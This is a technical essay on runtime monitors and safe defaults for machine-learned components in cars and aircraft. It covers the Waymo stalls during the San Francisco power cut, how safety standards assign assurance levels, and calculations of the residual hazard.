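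Some outputs have no obvious safe default. If a component lists the pedestrians in view, an empty list is dangerous, and a list that puts pedestrians everywhere stops the car permanently. Fenn and colleagues describe a method that modifies such outputs instead of replacing them. It enlarges the box that the network draws around each detected object, by a factor based on how well the boxes matched the real objects in training, so that the object should lie entirely inside. The method can't help with a pedestrian the network missed, because there is no box to enlarge. It also relies on the network performing as well on the road as in training.

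### Overriding with a worst-case value

Groß and colleagues studied replacement in platooning, where one vehicle follows another at a short distance. The gap it needs is its own stopping distance minus the braking distance of the vehicle in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v and w are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is the most it might accelerate before it reacts. The braking rate the follower can count on is b, and the hardest the leader may brake is c. A negative result counts as zero. Friction limits c to μg, where μ is the leader's friction coefficient, which a learned component estimates.

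For the leading car, the safe default is the highest possible friction, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1. More grip lets the leader stop sooner, so the follower needs more room. For a car's own braking, the safe default is the lowest value. The safe default therefore depends on how the quantity is used, and a monitor that serves both uses has to send two different numbers, or a flag that lets each program choose its own. At 25 metres per second, combining both worst cases gives a gap of about 290 metres (the follower's stopping distance of 319 metres minus the leader's 29), excluding any allowance for reaction time.

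The system can avoid such gaps most of the time by using the learned estimate when that estimate is certain enough. In the simplest pattern, the uncertainty supervisor, the component sends a value together with an uncertainty, which is an upper bound on the probability that the value is wrong in the dangerous direction. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with the default. The safety margin selector instead receives the uncertainty for every possible value, so it can pick the least pessimistic value that meets the threshold.

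The difference is clearest for a car's own braking. Suppose the component's best estimate of friction is 0.7, its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system accepts a risk of one in 100,000 that the true friction is lower than the value it uses. The selector subtracts about 4.3 standard deviations and sends 0.49, which gives a braking distance of 65 metres. With a supervisor, the component has to choose the margin itself. A margin of 0.25 would pass, but if the component subtracts only 0.2 and reports 0.5, the risk is about one in 32,000, which is too high. The supervisor then sends 0.1, and the braking distance becomes 319 metres.

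Both patterns have an adaptive version, in which the threshold depends on the situation. In the simulation, the system accepted an uncertainty of one in 100,000 while a human driver was supervising, which was half the time, and one in a million otherwise. Groß and colleagues calculated the average gap for speeds between 60 and 80 km/h and an assumed mix of weather:

| Source of the leader's friction value | Gap with 0.1 s reaction time | Gap with 0.8 s reaction time |
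|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Learned estimate, one fixed uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern shortened the gap by about 29 per cent with the fast reaction time and 13 per cent with the slower one. But with a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, neither the selector nor the supervisor improved on the worst case. If several quantities are uncertain, each gets only a share of the acceptable uncertainty, so the system overwrites each more often. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying the pattern to the final distance.

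These results show how much room the method saves if the uncertainties are right, but they don't show that the method is safe. The simulation calculated each uncertainty from the same distribution it used for the friction. A real component has to estimate its own uncertainty, and there is little data on the rare errors that matter at a threshold of one in 100,000.

### Objections to overriding

Fenn and colleagues call the non-adaptive patterns "value overriding", which they say works only if a worst-case value exists and engineers can establish it independently, by measurement, mathematical modelling or simulation. The reference distributions behind the replacement values must also be accurate. Both conditions can in principle be met for friction, because engineers can measure a road's grip directly. Many perception tasks have no such reference value.

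The most serious condition is that the component's own uncertainty estimate must be reliable. Adversarial or unfamiliar inputs can make a network give a wrong output with low uncertainty. If the friction network mistakes wet leaves for dry asphalt and reports 0.8 with a tiny uncertainty, the supervisor passes the value on and the selector barely lowers it. The system never uses the default, which would have been safe. Value overriding is therefore not a complete safety argument, although it remains useful against errors that the component reports with high uncertainty.

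The adaptive versions also depend on identifying the system's situation. Fenn and colleagues accept that existing sensors can sometimes do this, but in general the system would need trustworthy perception to decide how far to trust its perception.

Fenn and colleagues' last objection comes from aviation, where airworthiness rules require fail-safe design. One principle of fail-safe design is to keep margins for adverse conditions that nobody has defined or could foresee. Accepting more uncertainty for better performance whenever the risk seems low reduces that margin. The designer then has to show that nothing dangerous happens anywhere within the reduced margin, under all foreseeable conditions. Small reductions across many connected systems can also add up, until operations that everyone presumes to be safe carry much more risk than the regulator approved. They conclude that value overriding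 in its current form is unlikely to be acceptable in aviation, especially for functions with high assurance levels.

The objection is strongest against the adaptive versions, and the simulation suggests that a designer loses little by leaving them out. Making the safety margin selector adaptive shortened the gap by only 27 centimetres, whereas moving from a supervisor to a selector shortened it by two metres. The objection also partly applies to the plain versions, because any system that normally uses an estimate of 0.7 where it could have assumed 0.1 gives up some margin for speed. Human drivers already make this trade, since they don't treat every road as glaze ice, but it is less accepted in aviation.

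### Four tests for a default

A default has to be known independently of the learned component. The default of 0.1 meets this requirement because Groß and colleagues based it on the physical limits of road friction, not on a network's estimates. It is still an assumption, so engineers would have to confirm it by measurement before using it. A default set to the lowest friction the network reported last winter would not meet the requirement, because a network that overestimates friction on ice would also raise the default.

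The default must also be safe in every context where the monitor might send it. A friction value of 0.1 is the most cautious possible for a car's own braking, but the driving program may respond to it unsafely. If the program brakes the car hard from 90 to 34 km/h on a busy motorway, the vehicle behind may hit it. Bloomfield and colleagues say one weakness of monitors is that overzealous guards can make the wider system unsafe, and they recommend analysing and simulating the whole system early in the design. Here, that analysis could lead to a rule that the car slows gradually when it has no other sign of ice.

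The system must be able to reach the safe condition in time. Sending 0.1 changes the friction value the driving program uses, but not the car's actual grip. If the true friction is 0.1, the car can decelerate by at most about 1 metre per second squared. Slowing from 90 to 34 km/h then takes about 16 seconds and 273 metres, and during that time the car can't stop within 46 metres. The default protects the car fully only if the monitor rejects the estimate before the car reaches the ice, or if the road ahead happens to be clear.

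Finally, the system has to be able to stay in the default condition. In its guidance on failed software updates, the Safety Critical Systems Club advises that every system should have a safe state it can maintain "for a considerable period". A car can drive at 34 km/h for a few minutes on most roads, but it shouldn't do so for an hour on a motorway. A default that is safe only for a while therefore needs a time limit and a further step, such as leaving at the next exit. Bloomfield and colleagues describe recovery actions that could serve as such steps: overriding the controller briefly, continuing at reduced speed or capability, halting in a safe state from which the system can resume, or aborting. Aborting means returning to the starting point or entering a safe state from which the system can't recover by itself.

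### Flags, latches and rapid switching

A monitor should tell the receiving program when it has substituted a default. If it sent only the default value of 0.1, a program that warns other drivers about ice would report ice every time the camera lens got dirty. The simplest solution is to send the value and a flag in the same message, so that the flag always matches the value. A program that only needs a number can use the default, and one with better options can switch to them when the flag is set.

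The designer must also decide how the system returns to the learned estimate. Suppose the temperature hovers around 3 degrees, the limit of the thermometer rule, while the network keeps reporting 0.7. The monitor might then alternate between 0.7 and 0.1 several times a minute, and the car's target speed would jump with it. This switching is unsafe, even though each value may be safe by itself. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that recovery actions that trigger too easily reduce confidence in the system's stability and may restrict the learned component so much that it becomes less effective.

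One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different limits for leaving and returning. The thermometer rule could start rejecting high estimates below 3 degrees and accept them again only above 5. Another is to make the fall immediate and the return slow, as in this program, which starts with a value of 0.1 and a count of zero:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    if the new estimate e passes every check:
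        passes = passes + 1
    else:
        passes = 0

    if passes >= 20:
        value = the lower of e and (value + 0.01)
        flag = "estimate"
    else:
        value = 0.1
        flag = "default"

    send value and flag together
```

After a single failed check, the monitor waits for two seconds of good estimates and then lets the value rise by at most 0.1 per second, so returning to 0.7 takes about eight seconds. Because that is a long delay for one lost picture, a designer might let the monitor hold the previous value for up to half a second when an estimate is merely missing. If the thermometer rule rejected the estimate, the monitor should send the default at once, because the cold makes the previous value doubtful too.

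A latch keeps the default in place until something resets it. For example, after three substitutions in ten minutes, the monitor could stay at the default of 0.1 until the car has parked and passed a self-test. Repeated rejections often point to a lasting fault, and each time the monitor automatically returns to a faulty component's output, another wrong value could pass the checks. But a latch also turns a brief disturbance into a long loss of function, so it is suitable only if the default is sustainable.

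The limits that control switching need as much assurance as the rest of the monitor. Fenn and colleagues point out that switching in the right regions may itself be a safety property, yet engineers may define those regions while developing the learned component, with less rigour than the monitor requires. For example, if a machine-learning team finds by experiment that its network fails on images below a certain brightness, that threshold becomes part of the trusted monitor, and someone must check it to the monitor's standard.

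### Stopping as a default: the San Francisco power cut

The most obvious default for a vehicle is to stop. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo driverless taxis stopped at these lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of the intersection, and other cars had to swerve around them.

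Waymo's accounts confirm that a default behaviour contributed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed, and Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits until someone answers. From about 5 p.m., there were far more requests than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The company said it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

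Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when the car was classed as unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. We can't tell from these figures how many stops the waiting rule caused. Waymo says some had other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether a car really needed help.

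The consequences were serious in a few cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The SFMTA thinks its records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, but admits it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

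Waiting for confirmation was therefore one cause among several. Without the power cut there would have been few requests, and with enough remote staff the waits would have been short. The power cut worked like a common-cause failure, because it both triggered the cars' requests and overloaded the staff who had to answer them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks also failed, which could have cut cars off from help entirely, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Waymo's filing describes how the cars behaved but not the software that made them wait, so the case is evidence about stopping as a default, not about any particular monitor.

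Stopping does well on two of the four tests. Engineers know what it means without consulting a learned component, and a car approaching an intersection can do it within seconds. But it isn't safe in every context. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, so a safe state would be a stop off the road. Stopping also isn't sustainable if it depends on an answer that may not come.

The number of cars also mattered. One stationary taxi is usually a nuisance, but hundreds of cars with the same default can stop at once for the same reason. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking each other, so freeing one could require moving another first, which is hard to manage if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. A designer therefore has to test a default with the whole fleet using it, as well as with a single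 vehicle.

Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Like the adaptive uncertainty supervisor, this marking uses information about the situation to change how uncertain a car can be before it falls back on the default. It should shorten the queue, but cars will cross more dark intersections without a human check, and it depends on someone marking the right region in time. A time limit on waiting would address the other weakness. After a minute without an answer, for example, the car could pull over to the kerb, as Waymo eventually directed its fleet to do. That would require a fallback controller that can find a safe place to stop and get there through a junction with no working lights.

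## How do safety standards let a trusted monitor lower the demands on the AI?

By sending a safe default in time, a monitor limits the harm a learned component can do. Some safety standards therefore allow the component to be developed less rigorously, but the monitor, the switch and the default must then meet the original requirement in full.

In the friction example, the driving program must never receive a value dangerously far above the true friction. If the network worked alone, engineers would have to develop it to the assurance level set for that requirement. With a monitor, they develop the monitor and the default to that level, and the network to a lower one.

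A trusted monitor lowers only the requirements on the network that guard against wrong values. It can't produce a friction estimate when the network fails to, so the network must still meet any requirement on how often the estimate is available. Fenn and colleagues state the same limit for the lower assurance level in aviation.

### What the levels mean

An assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could cause. In civil aviation, level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects, and E is for functions with no effect on safety. Engineers assign a level to each aircraft function first, then to the software and hardware that perform it.

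ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, combines judgements of how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily people could still avoid the accident. The result is a level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), meaning an ordinary quality process is enough. D is the strictest level, unlike in aviation, where A is the strictest.

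| Field | Standard | Levels, least to most strict | Route to a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | ARP4754A | E, D, C, B, A | An independent monitor or backup at the higher level |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | QM, A, B, C, D | Splitting a requirement between independent elements |
| Medical device software | IEC 62304 | A, B, C | Segregation from more critical software |

LDRA sells software-testing tools, and its article *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software* explains the medical rule. Developers may give each piece of software its own class if they explain how they keep the pieces from harming one another. They don't need separate hardware, because the standard accepts any mechanism that works. But segregation alone does not stop a wrong value that one program legitimately sends to another, so LDRA also recommends that the receiving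 program treat data from a learned component as untrusted, and that developers consider a "guardian" application to check it.

A reduced level can still be demanding. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Level C drops the most demanding test-coverage requirements and much of the independent checking, which saves developers of conventional software a lot of work. But moving a trained network from A to C leaves the main obstacle in place, because level C still requires detailed written requirements that engineers can trace to the code, and a trained network has no such requirements.

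### Aviation: a level A monitor around a level C function

For conventional systems, the engineering society SAE's guidelines for developing civil aircraft, ARP4754A (revised in 2023 as ARP4754B), let a trusted monitor lower the assurance level required of the function it checks. According to Fenn and colleagues, a typical arrangement puts level A on a simple monitor and level C on the complex function. The guidelines also allow a level A main function with a level C backup if the two are sufficiently independent. For a learned component, Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the main and backup levels, with level C for the learned function and level A for the fallback controller. If the design has both a monitor and a fallback controller, each needs level A.

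They list what current development processes require when the trusted parts are at level A:

- Engineers must assure the learned function to at least level C, and may take credit for the reduction only once in the whole design.
- The system must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

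The rule that credit can be taken only once prevents double counting. Suppose an aircraft's designers have already lowered a function's assurance level from A to C because a separate system protects against its errors. If they later add a monitor inside that function, they can't use it to lower the learned part from C to E.

The requirement to detect every failure condition is very strict. The friction monitor does not meet it, because a steady estimate of 0.8 on wet leaves passes all its checks. A monitor that detected 99 per cent of dangerous estimates would greatly reduce the risk but still wouldn't meet the requirement.

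Isolation is easier to achieve. Engineers can give the monitor its own processor, memory and power supply, so that a crash or an endless loop in the network's software can't stop it. Fenn and colleagues think this condition can be met in principle, but they consider it unclear whether engineers can meet the other two, which are bringing a learned function up to level C and detecting all of its failures. A later paper, cited by *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), describes a runway-sign classifier as certifiable at level C, but that claim does not amount to a regulator's approval.

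Engineers also have to decide where the learned function ends. Ordinary software usually resizes a camera picture and adjusts its brightness before the picture reaches the network. If the monitor uses the same prepared picture, it cannot tell that the original was too dark once the software has brightened it. The monitor would also depend on software developed to level C, which engineers would then have to raise to level A. Fenn and colleagues describe an alternative in which a separate, highly assured function prepares the monitor's inputs, and routine processing for the network stays at the lower level.

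A trusted conventional channel lowers the assurance level the learned component needs only if it protects against that component's errors. In the collision-avoidance system described earlier, a lookup table takes over from the neural networks where they perform poorly, but it doesn't correct their mistakes elsewhere. Fenn and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks need the full assurance level.

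### Cars: splitting level D

ISO 26262 calls the exchange decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to independent elements. Each must satisfy the original requirement by itself. A level D requirement can become two at level B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM.

In the standard's notation, the last of these is D(D) and QM(D), where the letter in brackets is the original level. That level still applies when engineers integrate the two elements and review the result. If one element performs the function and the other protects against its failures, the protective element should get the higher level. In the friction example, the monitor would get D(D) and the network QM(D).

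QM(D) requires only an ordinary quality process for the network, which is less than aviation's level C requires. But the safety argument then can't rely on the network at all. The monitor's D(D) is as demanding as an undivided D, so engineers save effort on the network but not on the monitor.

Engineers must also show that the elements are independent by analysing two kinds of dependent failure. In a common-cause failure, one event makes both elements fail, as when a faulty wheel-speed sensor sends wrong data to both the network and a wheel-slip check. In a cascading failure, one element makes the other fail, for example by overwriting its memory or using all the processor's time. The two programs may share a processor if engineers can prevent this interference. The design needs a safety measure to control every plausible dependent failure. If the elements are not independent enough, the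 lower level isn't justified. Decomposition doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures, because it addresses mistakes in development, not worn-out parts.

The rule that each requirement must be enough by itself creates the same difficulty as aviation's demand for complete detection. The friction monitor can't guarantee that it will keep every dangerously high value from reaching the driving program, but it can guarantee something narrower, such as that no value above 0.5 gets through when the thermometer reads below 3 degrees. Engineers could decompose that narrower requirement and leave the network at QM for it. But a value of 0.5 is still dangerous on ice, so they would need other evidence about the remaining errors, and some of that evidence would have to concern the network.

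ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, such as a programming fault or a broken chip. A network that runs as its developers built it but misjudges wet leaves has not malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are unsafe because they don't perform well enough. It has no levels to split. Developers following it look for the conditions that make a function unsafe and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A network labeled QM(D) may therefore still need extensive testing on leaves, ice and unusual surfaces.

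### What runtime assurance guidance asks of each part

ARP4754A and ISO 26262 distribute levels between the parts of a system but give less guidance on building a monitor for a learned component. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021) is more specific. It is the finished second edition of the runtime assurance standard that Nagarajan and colleagues described in draft. It is meant for functions not developed through accepted aviation processes, including machine learning and off-the-shelf products whose source code is unavailable. Runtime assurance may replace or supplement the usual development evidence.

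The trusted parts must reach the assurance level the system's safety assessment requires. In the draft, Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this is the level the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If the function is critical enough to need level A, the parts that protect against its errors need level A too.

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, give NASA's preliminary recommendations, which are meant to inform American regulators and industry standards. They compared their list with F3269-21 and found that the two mostly agree:

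| Trusted part | ASTM | Brat and Pai |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and gives the monitor only data that it can trust | The monitor should confirm that its inputs are valid, and each input should reach the right function |
| Monitor | Continuously evaluates the untrusted function, the larger system or both, and selects the source of the output | Should work in all foreseeable conditions and survive events that disable the function it observes |
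| Switch | Passes on exactly one output, from the source the monitor selected | Switching should not make the system unstable |
| Recovery function | Keeps the larger system in a safe state, and has an output ready when the monitor selects it | Should be safe from any state in which the monitor might call on it |

For a safe-default monitor, the recovery function may be no more than the stored default.

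F3269-21 permits operation only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can respond to it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers start with the conditions in which they want to use the untrusted function and look for any that lack this protection. They then add a monitor or recovery function to cover those conditions, or forbid operation in them. For example, if a drone can detect that it is leaving its permitted area but can't turn back in a strong wind, it is not allowed to fly in strong wind.

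The monitor also has to act early enough to keep the system within its predefined limits, because F3269-21 counts any violation of them as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The monitor must therefore intervene at a threshold inside those limits. The 2017 edition explains how to calculate the threshold by adding up the delays. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 20 metres per second. Its sensors need 0.2 seconds to report its position, the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to decide, the recovery function needs 0.2 seconds to respond, and the turn takes 4 seconds. These delays add up to 4.5 seconds, so a cautious designer would have the monitor intervene 90 metres before the boundary.

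Brat and Pai pay more attention to how engineers develop the monitor. They say its specification should come from the safety analysis of the whole system, and every part of its code should trace back to a requirement. They also want engineers to analyse how the monitor itself could cause accidents, for example by braking suddenly on a busy motorway. They accept that a highly critical monitor may need to raise more false alarms, and recommend recording its data so that engineers can investigate incidents.

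F3269-21 is meant to let developers update the untrusted function after certification without repeating most of the approval process. This could save a lot of work in machine learning, where developers often retrain their networks. But skipping those steps is safe only if the monitor also protects against the new version's errors. If engineers chose the friction monitor's brightness limits by testing the old network, they would have to check those limits again for the new one.

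### The monitor in a safety argument

Trusted parts can each meet their own requirements and still fail to work together. The 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues address this with a structured safety argument, in which evidence supports small claims that together support a larger one. Their example is a learned sensor with a monitor around it. One claim is about the sensor's own performance, another is that the guards detect when the sensor may leave its permitted region, and a third is that the recovery action brings it back.

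A further "side claim" explains why those three are enough to make the combined system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues say the structure is unremarkable and the important reasoning is in the side claim. For the friction monitor, the side claim would have to show that the estimates that pass the checks are either accurate enough or rare enough to accept, that the network and the monitor don't fail together too often, and that the default takes effect in time.

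The claim about the sensor can be fairly modest. One suggested example is that a developer using the technology of the time might plausibly claim, with 60 per cent confidence, that a system correctly identifies 95 per cent of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria. That claim alone could not support a strong safety argument, but even a modest claim needs support from trials and from how the developers selected the data and trained the network. The template therefore keeps the learned component inside the safety argument.

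Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or poorly supported. They collected examples at workshops with outside experts. A guard may take too long to run its checks, in which case engineers can simplify it. An attacker might deliberately trigger the guard so that the system keeps falling back to a degraded mode. A monitor may become outdated as the learned component or its surroundings change.

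The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that the conventional parts of a two-channel design may provide much of the assurance, but it presents this design as an example, not a preferred solution. It doesn't specify how far a monitor may lower the assurance level required of the learned component. Its guidance covers many industries, and it leaves certification details to each one. Engineers can cite the guidance to support the general idea, but they need a rule from their own industry to justify a particular level.

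### Rules written for machine learning

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, has been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, describes the development process in the standard as W-shaped, with a first V for design and validation and a second for implementation and verification on the target hardware. According to the paper, regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way of showing compliance with their rules.

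EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft of ED-324 until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an August 2025 meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met the earlier date.

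It is also uncertain how much credit the final standard will give for a monitor. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the committee, wrote in 2023 that the draft's guidance on system architecture was largely implicit. A designer who wanted a lower assurance level for a monitored network then had to rely on ARP4754A and meet its conditions.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is preparing its own rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list the aims as ensuring that AI is trustworthy and enabling its use in aviation.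 EASA's summary of the proposal doesn't mention a lower assurance level for a monitored component, so a designer can't assume that the new rules will allow one.

In December 2024, ISO released ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adapts the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI but replaces neither, so a manufacturer that wants a lower level for a monitored network must still satisfy ISO 26262's decomposition rules, including the independence requirement.

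### Is a guarded black box enough?

These rules leave room for disagreement about how much anyone needs to know about the learned component. According to LDRA, a paper by Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland argues that a control system can be a black box, possibly containing AI, as long as it keeps the risk within acceptable limits. On this view, a trusted monitor that blocks every dangerous output would be enough, and there might be no need to examine the component at all.

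In the summary of *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that many machine-learning models are statistical models, and that a safety assessment would have to concentrate on the model in addition to the normal procedure. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the model unexamined, so the guarded black box is better treated as LDRA's recommendation than as Braband and Schäbe's conclusion.

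Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue more directly that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, because nobody knows exactly how they work, and should check them from outside while the system runs. They think engineering a system that uses AI safely is more promising than trying to make the AI itself trustworthy. In their view, testing the finished system isn't enough, and engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties required of it. They accept that a guard for perception may itself need AI, which would have to differ from the main system and be demonstrably more reliable.

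Brat and Pai disagree with treating the monitor as a substitute for evidence about the component. They state in their recommendations that runtime assurance does not remove the obligation to assure the function it observes. They reason that safety has to hold for the whole integrated system, and that evidence about the component adds a layer of defence against unexpected interactions. They recognise that F3269-21 is more permissive, since it accepts functions without traditional assurance, but point out that it also instructs designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. Someone still has to examine the function to judge whether it is poorly designed.

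Nagarajan and colleagues draw on earlier work about autopilots to argue that developers can take partial credit for assurance work they have already done on the untrusted function, rather than treating it as a complete black box. A friction network's developers might be unable to meet level C in full but still have careful records of their data, tests on known surfaces and a list of conditions in which the network performs badly. That evidence would help engineers decide what the monitor has to check.

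How much evidence the component needs depends on what the monitor can guarantee. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary can use a trusted position sensor and turn the drone back whatever the autopilot does. If the monitor works in every condition in which the drone may fly, the autopilot's error rate hardly matters for keeping the drone inside the boundary, though it still determines how often the monitor interrupts the flight. The friction monitor provides no such guarantee because it misses some dangerous estimates, and the number that reach the driving program depends on how often the network produces them. Engineers therefore have to measure the network's errors, especially those the monitor misses.

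## How much does the monitor reduce the risk, in numbers?

A dangerous friction value can reach the driving program in two ways. The network may produce one that the monitor fails to reject, or the monitor may send its default on a road where the default is itself too high. The residual hazard h is the probability that either happens:

h = p(1 − c) + s·q

Here p is the share of the network's outputs that are dangerous and c is the monitor's coverage, so p(1 − c) is the share that are dangerous and get through. The substitution rate s is the share of all outputs that the monitor replaces, and q is the chance that the default is dangerous when the monitor sends it. If the monitor wrongly rejects a share f of the acceptable outputs (the false-alarm rate), then

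s = p·c + (1 − p)·f

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 outputs, and the monitor has 99 per cent coverage and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. In a million outputs, 100 are dangerous. The monitor rejects 99 of them and misses one. It also rejects 9,999 acceptable outputs, so it sends the default 10,098 times.

### How often the network may be wrong

If the default is never dangerous, only the missed errors count. For a target T, the network may then produce dangerous outputs at a rate of up to T/(1 − c). With a target of one in a million, this gives:

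| Coverage | Tolerable rate of dangerous outputs |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100 |

This puts numbers on the exchange that safety standards express in assurance levels. The result is very sensitive to small changes in coverage. If engineers believe the coverage is 99.99 per cent but it is really 99.9 per cent, ten times as many dangerous values get through as they expect.

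The unit used to count errors also matters. At ten outputs a second, one dangerous value per million outputs means about one every 28 hours of driving. But errors tend to come in runs, because a network that misjudges a patch of ice usually does so in many successive pictures. Engineers may therefore prefer to count episodes, such as stretches of road on which the estimate is too high. The formulas work for either unit, as long as every rate uses the same one.

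### When the default is dangerous

Suppose the default is dangerous once in 10,000 times the monitor sends it. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, s is slightly more than 1 per cent, so s·q is slightly more than one in a million. The hazard from the defaults alone exceeds the target, however good the network is. In the example above, missed errors add another one in a million, bringing the residual hazard to about twice the target.

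Solving the two formulas for p gives the tolerable error rate when the default carries some risk:

p = (T − f·q) / ((1 − c) + q(c − f))

If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the network is allowed about one dangerous error in 11,200 outputs at 99 per cent coverage, which is close to the figure in the table. At 99.99 per cent coverage, it is allowed about one in 222 instead of one in 100. Even with perfect coverage, the limit would be one in 111, because a worse network would make the monitor send the default too often.

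A monitor can also increase the risk. If the network makes a dangerous error only once in ten million outputs, a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the same default raises the hazard tenfold, to about one in a million. The monitor reduces the risk only if q is smaller than the share of its rejections that were justified (p·c/s). *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a measure called Safety Gain, which compares the system's safety with and without the monitor and is negative when the monitor makes the system less safe. The paper also uses the term "residual hazard", but to mean the gap in safety between the monitored system and one with an ideal model.

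A single average for q can be misleading. The default of 0.2 is too high on glaze ice, where friction may be 0.14, and the network's dangerous overestimates happen mostly on slippery roads. If a tenth of the justified rejections happen on glaze ice and all the false alarms on dry roads, the monitor sends about ten dangerous defaults per million outputs, which is ten times the target, even though only about one default in a thousand is dangerous. Engineers should measure q separately for justified rejections and false alarms.

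False alarms can also happen when they are most dangerous. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and took them as a sign that a data bus had failed. It triggered a reset of the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but the roll rates were real, and the emergency that produced them was also when the pilots most needed their instruments.

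### Doubt about the monitor itself

These calculations assume that the monitor works as it did in testing. But if the engineers tested the friction monitor with temperatures in Celsius and the production car's thermometer reports Fahrenheit, the rule for temperatures below 3 degrees would almost never apply on an icy road.

If d is the probability that some such mistake makes the monitor useless, the hazard from missed errors becomes

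h = p × (d + (1 − d)(1 − c))

If d is 0.1 per cent, the monitor can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1,000, even if its coverage is perfect whenever it works. With 99.99 per cent coverage, the factor is about 909, compared with 10,000 if d were zero. The tolerable rate of dangerous outputs therefore drops from one in 100 to about one in 1,100.

At that point better checks would make little difference, and the engineers need stronger evidence that the monitor's design is right. The 0.1 per cent is how likely they think it is that the design contains the mistake, not how often the monitor fails. If the mistake is there, every car with the monitor is unprotected.

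### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

The network and the monitor may fail together more often than the product of their failure rates suggests. If each fails once in a thousand times, that product is one in a million, but it is only correct if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby point out that careful experiments have shown that separately developed programs do not fail independently. Some situations are harder than others, so if one program fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other is more likely to fail too.

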